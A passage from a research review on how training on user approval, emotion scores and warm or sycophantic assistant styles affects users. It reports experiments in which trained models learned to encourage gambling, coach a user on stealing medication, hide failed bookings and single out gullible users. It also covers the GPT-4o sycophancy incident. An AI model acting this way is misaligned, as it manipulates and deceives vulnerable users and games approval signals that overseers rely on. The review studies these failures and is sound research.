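| Therapy-talk | Has a problem such as gambling and wants to carry on | Support for carrying on | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of the failure | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
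| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In most environments, another copy of the original Llama model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. For action-advice, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini instead, because Llama wasn't realistic enough. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the updated model. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is the kind of feedback companies get from their users.

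Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit wonders about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model calls this a loan, advises her on how not to get caught and says it is proud of her. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same training.

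These conversations were short, with one model reply in therapy-talk and political-questions and two in the other environments. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. The experiments therefore show a model taking advantage of a dependence the user already had, and provide little evidence about whether approval training teaches a model to build up dependence. The researchers chose the term "feedback gaming" partly for this reason, since "tampering" suggested deeper and more lasting changes in the user. The action-advice environment comes closest to steering, because the model's reply changes the probability that the user goes ahead.

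### Finding the vulnerable 2%

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their gambling probably don't want it to encourage them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who didn't. Each user's message came with a short profile labelled as the AI's memory, which implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

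Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and went on giving the rest appropriate advice. This is what the reward favours. If the model couldn't tell users apart, a harmful reply would pay only if

p · g > (1 − p) · l

where p is the share of gameable users, g is the reward gained with one of them and l is the reward lost with anyone else. At p = 0.02, the loss would have to be less than 1/49 of the gain. A model that can tell them apart collects g from the 2% and loses nothing with the others.

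The word "gullible" might have made this too easy, so the researchers tested other cues, with an even split between the two kinds of user. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the gameable users faster than it had with the original profiles, possibly because a safety-trained model is more careful when it reads that someone is gullible. In another version, there were no profiles and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to work out which kind it was talking to during the conversation. After training, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others. In POMDP terms, its replies depended on evidence about a hidden state, although the researchers had not built in an explicit belief update.

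When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Training had not included any written reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect. They may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies, and Williams and colleagues are reluctant to infer intent from them.

### Mitigations that moved the problem

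Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It improved the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought it worked. The tests were poor detectors anyway, since models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of therapy-talk users were gameable, the scores showed no difference.

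The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoing often reduced the harm, but none of the four was clearly best. In booking-assistance, vetoing stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The veto model missed this even though its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the veto model caught most of the bad conversations, but the trained model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

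### What simulated users can show

In these experiments, a model played the users, and the researchers told it what to reward. The results therefore cannot show how many real people, if any, give a thumbs-up to encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues describe action-advice as unrealistic because a harmful act in that setting reliably leads to better ratings. A booking tool that always fails is also unrealistic.

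Simulation can show that if some users give gameable feedback, a model will learn to find them through ordinary training, and common safeguards may not prevent this. The 2% result means that the argument needs only a small share of such users, so a critic has to claim that hardly anyone gives gameable feedback, not merely that most people don't. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million.

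Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators should be harder to manipulate than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual evaluator. But wrong answers about code are much less harmful than encouraging an addiction, so the study better supports the claim that this training can teach models to mislead people than the claim that the harm would be severe.

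### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem affected real users a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was not what it wanted. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

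The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

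A small change in weights can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal 0.8, the candid reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66. At equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The order changes when the weight on approval passes 0.4. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's accounts give neither the real weights nor a test of each change's contribution, so it remains unclear how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

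OpenAI's user trial before release missed the problem because it measured user approval, which the model had also been trained on. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used it. If a model has learned to earn approval through flattery, such a trial will show an improvement. The other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

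Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user metrics look good, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try models early and comment on them.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage advice that pleases Ana tonight but annoys her next week. It would not help if the assistant makes her more attached to it, because her satisfaction would rise with her attachment. In Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward processes, optimizing over a longer horizon can itself create an incentive to change the user.

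### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance when it released the GPT-4o update, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. In October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model, focusing on emotional reliance, psychosis or mania, and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped, and responses that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65–80% less common.

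The update came with a new test, which OpenAI defines as checking that the model does not produce content its policies disallow on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". A language model grades the test. The next month, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI made the test part of its standard review before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a harder version, in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into bad behaviour over a long conversation and adapts to its replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy.

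| Model | Emotional reliance: share of compliant messages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.957 |

Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.5 broke the policy in 8.5% of its messages, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, did better than GPT-5.5 but still worse than GPT-5.4. Because the score is a rate per message, it can make long conversations look safer than they are. If violations were independent, a ten-message conversation with Sol would have a 38% chance of containing at least one. Real violations probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower that figure. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

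OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists emotional reliance among its tests for users under 18, on which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. For these users, the model must not present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. It should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

These tests all examine what the model writes, and none measures the user's state. An assistant could pass them all by never claiming to be Ana's friend, and she could still come to rely on it because it is pleasant, patient and available at eleven at night. Users' reactions to the loss of GPT-4o show that assessing a model's replies may reveal little about users' attachment to it. When OpenAI retired the model in early 2026, thousands protested, and many said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not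 What Changed*, scored 2,100 responses from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini to emotionally difficult conversations and found no statistically significant difference in empathy. Either the scoring failed to capture something that users felt, or users had lost something other than empathy.

### Emotion scores as reward

Some researchers directly reward a model based on the user's feelings. An early example is *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018), which added simulated users' sentiment to the reward for a bus information system because the usual reward for completing the task didn't reflect how the user felt.

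Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, use nothing but the user's feelings as the reward, apart from a penalty for replies in the wrong format. They have a language model, DeepSeek-V3, play a user with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user reasons about how the reply made it feel and updates an emotion score e between 0 and 100. When the conversation ends, after ten turns at most, the reward is

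r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the final score. The instructions to the model in training state the aim openly: to improve a friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer". In this report's terms, they ask it to raise rapport.

The training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's performance in mathematics hardly declined. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both the training and the benchmark. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 responds well to.

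Wang and colleagues took several precautions against reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward. The simulated user has to derive each change in score from its persona and goals, in reasoning that a researcher can read. The simulated users also vary, which makes it harder for a single trick to work on all of them. The researchers also checked that the model wasn't raising its score simply by writing more. They call the scores "verifiable", meaning that one can trace how the simulated user arrived at them, but nobody verifies that the user is better off.

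As one would expect, praise became more common, and "deep empathy" became about eight times as common in the best version of the model. Advice remained rare, but it went from lowering the score to raising it, so the model seems to have learned when advice is welcome. Some forms of deep empathy are more worrying. These include agreeing with the user through self-disclosure and telling stories from the supporter's own life, which a language model would have to make up. The results don't show how often the model made up such stories.

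Wang and colleagues also trained the model with simulated users who were more reserved and accepted fewer of its approaches. It scored 66.4, compared with 79.2 for the model trained with easier users. It also did worse when tested on the demanding users, scoring 44.7 to the other model's 59.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict users give a weak model too little to learn from. These results mean that a developer who picks simulated users by the scores they lead to will tend to pick ones who are easy to please.

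Other designs change when and how the user's reaction is scored. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) has a simulated user react to several alternative replies, scores the resulting emotion as +1, 0 or −1, and rewards each reply relative to the others. If Ana is so upset that three replies leave her unhappy and one leaves her neutral, the neutral one gets the highest reward. *EIBench* (2026) tracks the strength of the user's negative emotion and the state of the relationship, and gives credit at each turn when the user becomes less upset or more willing to engage. Scoring each turn shows which reply helped, but a reply that upsets Ana by telling her something she needs to hear loses credit at that turn, even if the conversation ends well.

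| | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT | RLVER's emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Real users who choose to click | A language model playing the user |
| Coverage | Only the replies people rate | Every reply, with the final score as the reward |
| What it reflects | Approval, for whatever reason | How the simulated user feels |
| What it misses | Errors the user doesn't notice, and later regret | Whether the user was right, and anything after the conversation |

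Training a model on an emotion score steers users more explicitly than training it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the reward is itself an estimate of a user state. Users can give a thumbs-up to a useful answer that left them in no particular mood.

### When approval tracks real help

There is still a good case for using approval. People often know whether an answer solved their problem, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Williams and colleagues expect many people in real therapy-like conversations to reward a hard truth over validation. For someone who is lonely or upset, feeling better is also part of being helped. OpenAI was watching user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

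When someone other than the user can judge the answer, developers could test the two readings by comparing users' approval of correct answers that contradict them with their approval of wrong answers that agree with them. For advice without a right answer, developers could ask a user like Ana to rate the same conversation again a month later, once she has spoken to her sister or decided not to. If approval reflects how much the advice helped, the two ratings should mostly agree. A month of growing attachment could also affect the second rating, so it would be worth recording what happened as well as how she feels about it.

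A high overall correlation between approval and help can hide a small group of users for whom approval rewards harm. Suppose half of all replies help and half harm, and approval matches help perfectly for 98% of users but is exactly reversed for the other 2%. The correlation is still 0.96, yet training on that approval would reward a model for treating the 2% as the model in therapy-talk did. Developers would need to measure the correlation separately for different groups of users, and measure it again after training, because a model trained on approval may learn to produce replies that win approval without helping.

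The most direct test of immediate approval as a training signal would be to train two versions of a model and assign users to them at random. One version would be trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings given right after a response, and the other on later ratings and checked outcomes. If users of both versions made equally good decisions and relied on the assistant to the same degree, immediate approval would be a good enough guide. If the first version got more thumbs-up ratings but its users made worse decisions, the extra approval would have come from something other than how much it helped them.

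## A month with a relationship-seeking AI

Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, argues that an AI system's influence on people depends on who the user is, how long they have been talking to the system and where they are using it, as well as on what it writes. Her team at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore prefers randomised trials with people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes one of these trials, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the paper on socioaffective alignment. Kirk and her colleagues built an assistant whose friendliness they could turn up or down, and had people talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

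### One vector, five settings

The researchers use "relationship-seeking" to describe two kinds of behaviour. The assistant gives human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. It also tries to build a relationship by gradually disclosing more about itself and signalling that it cares about the user.

To train the steering vector, the researchers needed pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one cold. Three language models wrote about 5,500 test cases, a fourth graded them, and they kept the best 89%. Splitting the longer conversations at each turn produced about 16,000 pairs.

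Inside a language model, text passes through a series of layers as long lists of numbers, the activations. The researchers add the steering vector v, a list of the same length, at one layer. They searched for the v that minimises this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

−log σ( β · d · [ log(P_d(warm) / P₀(warm)) − log(P_d(cold) / P₀(cold)) ] )

P₀ is the probability that the unmodified model gives a reply, and P_d is the probability after adding d · v. The number d is randomly +1 or −1, β is 0.1, and σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. If adding v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves the probability of the cold one, the bracket is log 2 + log 2, or 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. When d is −1, the loss falls by the same amount if subtracting v does the reverse. Training therefore adjusts v towards a single direction that makes the model warmer when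 added and colder when subtracted.

The team trained 32 such vectors and chose one for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, because it strongly changed the model's manner without making it incoherent. A multiplier λ sets the intensity. At +1 the full vector is added, at −1 it is subtracted, and at 0 the model is ordinary Llama. The trial used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a calibration study, 297 people rated how relationship-seeking the assistant was, and their ratings rose roughly linearly with λ. The median model released in 2025 would sit at about 0.28 on the λ scale.

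A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than the vector, but users can override it. When simulated users asked mid-conversation for the model to act as a close friend or just a tool, models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models strongly steered with the vector shifted by less than 0.25.

The vector that made Llama warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) describes a study with a similar result, in which five models retrained to sound warmer became about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Participants who preferred a warmer assistant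 may have done so partly because it agreed with them more.

### Twenty conversations each

The main study recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the population by age, gender and race. Each had 20 conversations of five to ten minutes. The researchers randomised three things:

- the value of λ;
- the topic, either emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates in which the assistant argued in favour;
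- memory, meaning that the assistant either received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, with instructions to use them, or started afresh each day.

Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session under the same range of settings and answered a survey about a month later.

The main results compare people who used a warm assistant (λ above zero) with people who used a cold one (λ below zero). The cold assistants were colder than Llama normally is, so making an ordinary assistant warmer would probably produce smaller differences than these. The researchers left λ = 0 out of the main comparison because users could too easily change that version's behavior through conversation.

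| User state | What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | How engaging the assistant was | +7.40 |
| Liking | How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| Helpfulness | How helpful it was | +0.22, not significant |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
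| Reliance | Wishing to discuss problems between sessions, and having used its information or advice | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Future companionship | Likelihood of seeking company from AI | +5.83 |
| Friend or tool | Seeing the assistant as more like a friend | +14.48 |

Warmth made people feel much better understood, but it didn't make them feel better helped. None of these ratings measures trust, though helpfulness and the half of the reliance score that concerns acting on advice come closest. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of the assistant's manner.

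### Liking and wanting

Kirk's team borrows a distinction from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but some gamblers keep wanting to play even as they enjoy it less and less.

In the first conversation, participants found a warm assistant 11 points more engaging than a cold one, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. The warm assistant's ratings fell by 0.17 points per session and the cold one's rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold assistant. Developers often compare versions after a single conversation when they collect preferences for training. A company that did so here would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold.

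Wanting, by contrast, increased. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and rose faster with warmer assistants. The fitted slopes are about 2.4 points a week for an average warm assistant and 1.5 for an average cold one, so most of the growth had little to do with the vector. Perceived understanding fell by 1.70 points a week, and fell faster with warmer assistants.

A single rapport score would hide this. Suppose Ana rates her engagement with her assistant at 70 and her separation distress at 30 in the first week, then at 64 and 36 in the fourth. The average is 50 both times, although she enjoys the conversations less and minds their ending more. A model of her state needs at least two variables that change differently over time.

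Habituation gives one way to write the equation for liking. Let u be the assistant's warmth and a the warmth that Ana has got used to:

liking = base + k(u − a), and a_next = a + r(u − a)

If u stays constant, the difference between u and a shrinks by the same fraction r every session. As participants did, people with a warm assistant start above the base level and come down, while people with a cold one start below it and come up. A gap that shrinks from 11 points to 4 between the first and twentieth sessions implies an r of about 5%. Wanting needs a separate equation because it grew while this difference shrank.

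Kirk's team fitted straight lines instead. Over 20 sessions, a straight line and the habituation curve are always less than a point apart, so a month of conversations is too short to decide between them. If the straight line continued, people would come to prefer the cold assistant in the seventh week, whereas under habituation the warm one would still be about 2 points ahead.

The researchers also estimated a separate trend for each person.

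| | Separation distress rising | Separation distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study treats rising distress with falling liking as a sign of dependency. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm assistant rather than a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm assistant rather than political topics with a cold one. The published odds ratios imply that about 25% of people showed the pattern with the warm assistant versus 21% with the cold one in the first comparison, and about 27% versus 18% in the second.

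"Dependency" is a strong word for a profile that requires only that one measure falls and the other rises, however slightly. Roughly a fifth of the people with a cold assistant had it too. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports that a review of 12 studies concluded that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The trial's numbers are better read as small average shifts in wanting, which may matter a good deal for some people.

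### A better mood, but no better health

Participants who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. Their mood improved by 2.53 points more with a warm assistant than with a cold one, though the benefit faded over the month. That improvement would count as success under a reward like RLVER's emotion score.

Using a warm assistant rather than a cold one for a month had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness, which the researchers combined into an emotional health score and a social health score. Participants with warm and cold assistants differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These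 intervals make an average benefit of more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely, but they don't rule out larger benefits or harms in a small group of users.

After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only a single session, the political group had improved by 0.09, while the emotional group had hardly changed. The printed confidence interval for the 0.09 runs from 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

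### Where more warmth backfires

Attachment, engagement, seeing the assistant as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the assistant less and were less attached to it. The researchers doubt that garbled replies explain this drop, because the calibration study had found little loss of coherence. They compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

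This rules out some convenient transition functions, including the equation used earlier for Ana's rapport, in which doubling the warmth of the assistant's replies doubles the level at which her rapport settles. A modeller would have to replace warmth in that equation with a function of warmth that rises up to a moderate value and then falls.

Even then, the function might not describe any individual user. Each participant experienced only one setting, so the peak is in the group averages. Suppose half of all users would have attachment scores of 60, 50 and 20 at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other half would have 20, 50 and 60. The averages would be 40, 50 and 40, which peak at 0.5 although no user's own score does. Setting every assistant to 0.5 would then not maximize attachment for any user, and a developer trying to avoid attachment would learn little from the averages about which setting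 to give a particular user.

### What memory added

Participants noticed when the assistant had memory, rating how much it seemed to remember earlier conversations at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the assistant, or on their health, and most other effects were also null. But it did shift participants 2.98 points towards seeing the assistant as a friend, and made AI in general seem 4.53 points more conscious to them.

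One explanation is that warmth creates an impression of being remembered. Among people whose assistant had no memory, a warm assistant still seemed 13.2 points more personalised than a cold one. In a study by Sumida and colleagues, students who felt better remembered by a voice agent were more comfortable opening up to it the next day. But the researchers measured perceived memory, which a friendly manner can raise by itself, so the agent's warmth rather than its actual memory may explain the result.

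The assistant's memory in the trial consisted of summaries of short conversations over a single month. Someone who has told an assistant about her job, her sister and her landlord for a year might find it much harder to start again with another. The assistant also did not use its memory strategically. It could mention Ana's sister, but it could not adjust its warmth according to how attached Ana had become.

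### What the sadness measures

Participants reported separation distress by rating one statement each Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." On the last Friday the conversations were finished for good, and the average rise over the month came mainly from that week. The rise may therefore reflect a reaction to the ending more than a bond that grew steadily. Participants were also losing a paid activity that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Everyone faced the same ending, so this doesn't undermine the average difference between warm and cold assistants, but it weakens the claim that wanting builds up with exposure. Letting a random half of participants continue for another month, and telling them so in advance, would help separate a reaction to the ending from a growing bond.

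To check self-reports against behavior, the researchers let participants choose, just before the servers shut down, whether to say goodbye to their assistant or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took up their own time. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 points compared with 35.9), so the questionnaire answers were related to what people did. But the goodbyes are a poor measure of warmth's effect. Moderately warm assistants got the most, the coldest assistant also got many, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest assistant, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other warmth settings.

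People in the single-session study said goodbye less often. The paper describes participants as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but 2.02 is an odds ratio. It would put the single-session rate at about 28%, which makes a goodbye roughly one and a half times as likely after a month. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two studies at random, and those willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may have been more inclined to say goodbye from the start.

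Comparisons within each study don't have this problem. After a month with a warm assistant, people were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who had a cold one. A month after a single session, the difference was 1.29 points and not significant. This contrast is the better evidence that repetition matters, though it concerns only intentions. Gausen told her audience that people "actually sought more AI companionship", which goes beyond the trial's evidence because nobody tracked which apps participants used afterwards.

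### From a fixed dose to a target

Kirk's team fixed each participant's λ at the start. Engineers call this open-loop control, because the input doesn't respond to any measurement of the result. This design gives good evidence that an assistant's behaviour moves user states on average. A POMDP planner would have the harder task of estimating Ana's state and would have to keep adjusting its replies until she reached a chosen level of attachment.

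This is difficult because attachment rises with warmth up to a peak and then falls. Suppose a designer wants Ana to be more attached than she is, and the controller adds warmth whenever she falls short. Adding warmth works at λ = 0.25, but at λ = 0.75 it makes her less attached, so the controller adds still more and moves her further from the target. To avoid this, the controller would need information about which side of her peak she is on.

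Differences between people are also large compared with the effect of the vector. The gap in separation distress between those who said goodbye and those who didn't was about 30 points, five times the average difference between warm and cold. Choosing among fixed settings would leave most users far from any common target. An adaptive system might do better by learning how each person responds, but some people might barely respond.

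Finally, each participant's assistant kept the same manner throughout the trial. Because people habituate, a week of coldness after three weeks of warmth would probably feel colder than coldness from the start, and an assistant that was warm only occasionally might never become dull. Either pattern could have stronger effects than any constant setting. Researchers could test this with the same vector by drawing a new λ for each participant every week and, in another group, basing λ on the previous Friday's ratings. For safety, that group's target could be low distress. If its members ended up closer to the target than people on any fixed setting, that would show that a system can steer the state as well as affect it.

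### A trial in which the conditions made no difference

The OpenAI and MIT trial of 981 ChatGPT users, which also lasted four weeks, seems to contradict these results. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

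The two trials largely agree on loneliness and social life, since warmth made no detectable difference to social health either. They differ on emotional dependence, and much of that difference could come from what the researchers varied. An engaging voice changes how a reply sounds, while the steering vector changed what the assistant said about itself and the relationship. Kirk's team also compared versions steered in opposite directions from ordinary Llama. Their groups were larger too, with about 800 people on each side, compared with about 327 for each mode in Fang and colleagues' trial. Even so, Kirk's team only just detected the vector's effect of 2.71 points on reliance. With groups of 327 and equally varied answers, the same effect would probably not have been statistically significant.

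The results on topic are harder to reconcile. Emotional conversations clearly raised reliance in one trial, while personal conversations had no significant effect on emotional dependence in the other. Both trials measured these states by self-report, and differences in how they worded the questions may explain part of the discrepancy. Someone who has spent a month discussing her problems with an assistant has more reason to wish she could discuss them between sessions than someone who has been debating policy, even if she is no more dependent on it.

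Heavy use may harm people, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required, so those who were getting lonelier for other reasons may have turned to it more. Fang and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the chatbot more, and those who were more socially attracted to it, tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. That is the only direct link between trust and emotional reliance in either trial, and it could run in both directions. Ana might rely on the assistant because she trusts it, or trust it because she has come to rely on it.

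Both findings can be true. An assistant's manner can shift attachment by a few points on average, while the people who do worst are those who use it most, for reasons that may have little to do with its manner. The two could be connected if warmth makes people use an assistant more, but neither trial tested this. Participants with the steered assistant were limited to five to ten minutes each weekday, and those who wanted more time with it could report this only on Friday's questionnaire.

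## Sycophancy and memory over repeated conversations

The steering vector in the four-week trial made the assistant both warmer and more sycophantic, so the effects of warmth and sycophancy cannot be separated in that trial. Other researchers have varied only how much the assistant agrees with users, and some have tested whether storing information about users makes a model agree with them more.

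### How agreement could raise trust and rapport

Suppose Ana tells her assistant that she walked out of her sister's birthday dinner after an argument, and it replies that she was right to leave. She may feel understood, which is a large part of rapport. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points to self-affirmation theory, which holds that people want to protect their sense of self-worth. They therefore readily accept praise and tend to like whoever gives it. The paper also cites experiments in which a computer's flattery worked even on people who recognised it as insincere.

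Ana may also take the agreement as a sign that the assistant has good judgement, which can be a reasonable inference. Suppose she is 80% sure she was right to leave, and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge of family disputes. She expects a good judge to be right 90% of the time and a poor one 50%. A good judge would then agree with her with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor one with probability 0.5. Once the assistant agrees, the probability that it is a good judge rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The inference is wrong only because the assistant would have agreed whatever she had done.

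The assistant is also easier for Ana to talk to than a friend who might take her sister's side. She could come to rely on it more, and her friends could seem to take more effort by comparison.

### Agreement in a single conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models side with the user. They gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

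They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or a disapproving chatbot for eight turns. After this one conversation, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people with the disapproving one, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's competence 0.43 points higher, its integrity 0.45 points higher and their likelihood of returning to it 0.61 points higher.

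In the imagined disputes, participants played a person whom forum users had already judged to be in the wrong. If we accept that verdict, participants put more trust in the worse adviser, and the extra trust was unwarranted. But the comparison chatbot openly disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference may have come from criticism lowering trust rather than flattery raising it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

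One of the experiments with imagined disputes varied warmth and agreement separately. Agreement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like style did not significantly affect either. In the other experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its agreement swayed their judgement just as much. People who report low trust in a chatbot may therefore still be swayed by its flattery.

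### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people, representative of US adults in age, gender and ethnicity, to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, about situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. For the neutral one, the researchers used a second model call to remove validating language from its replies.

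The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. The ratings use seven-point scales. Cohen's d is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation.

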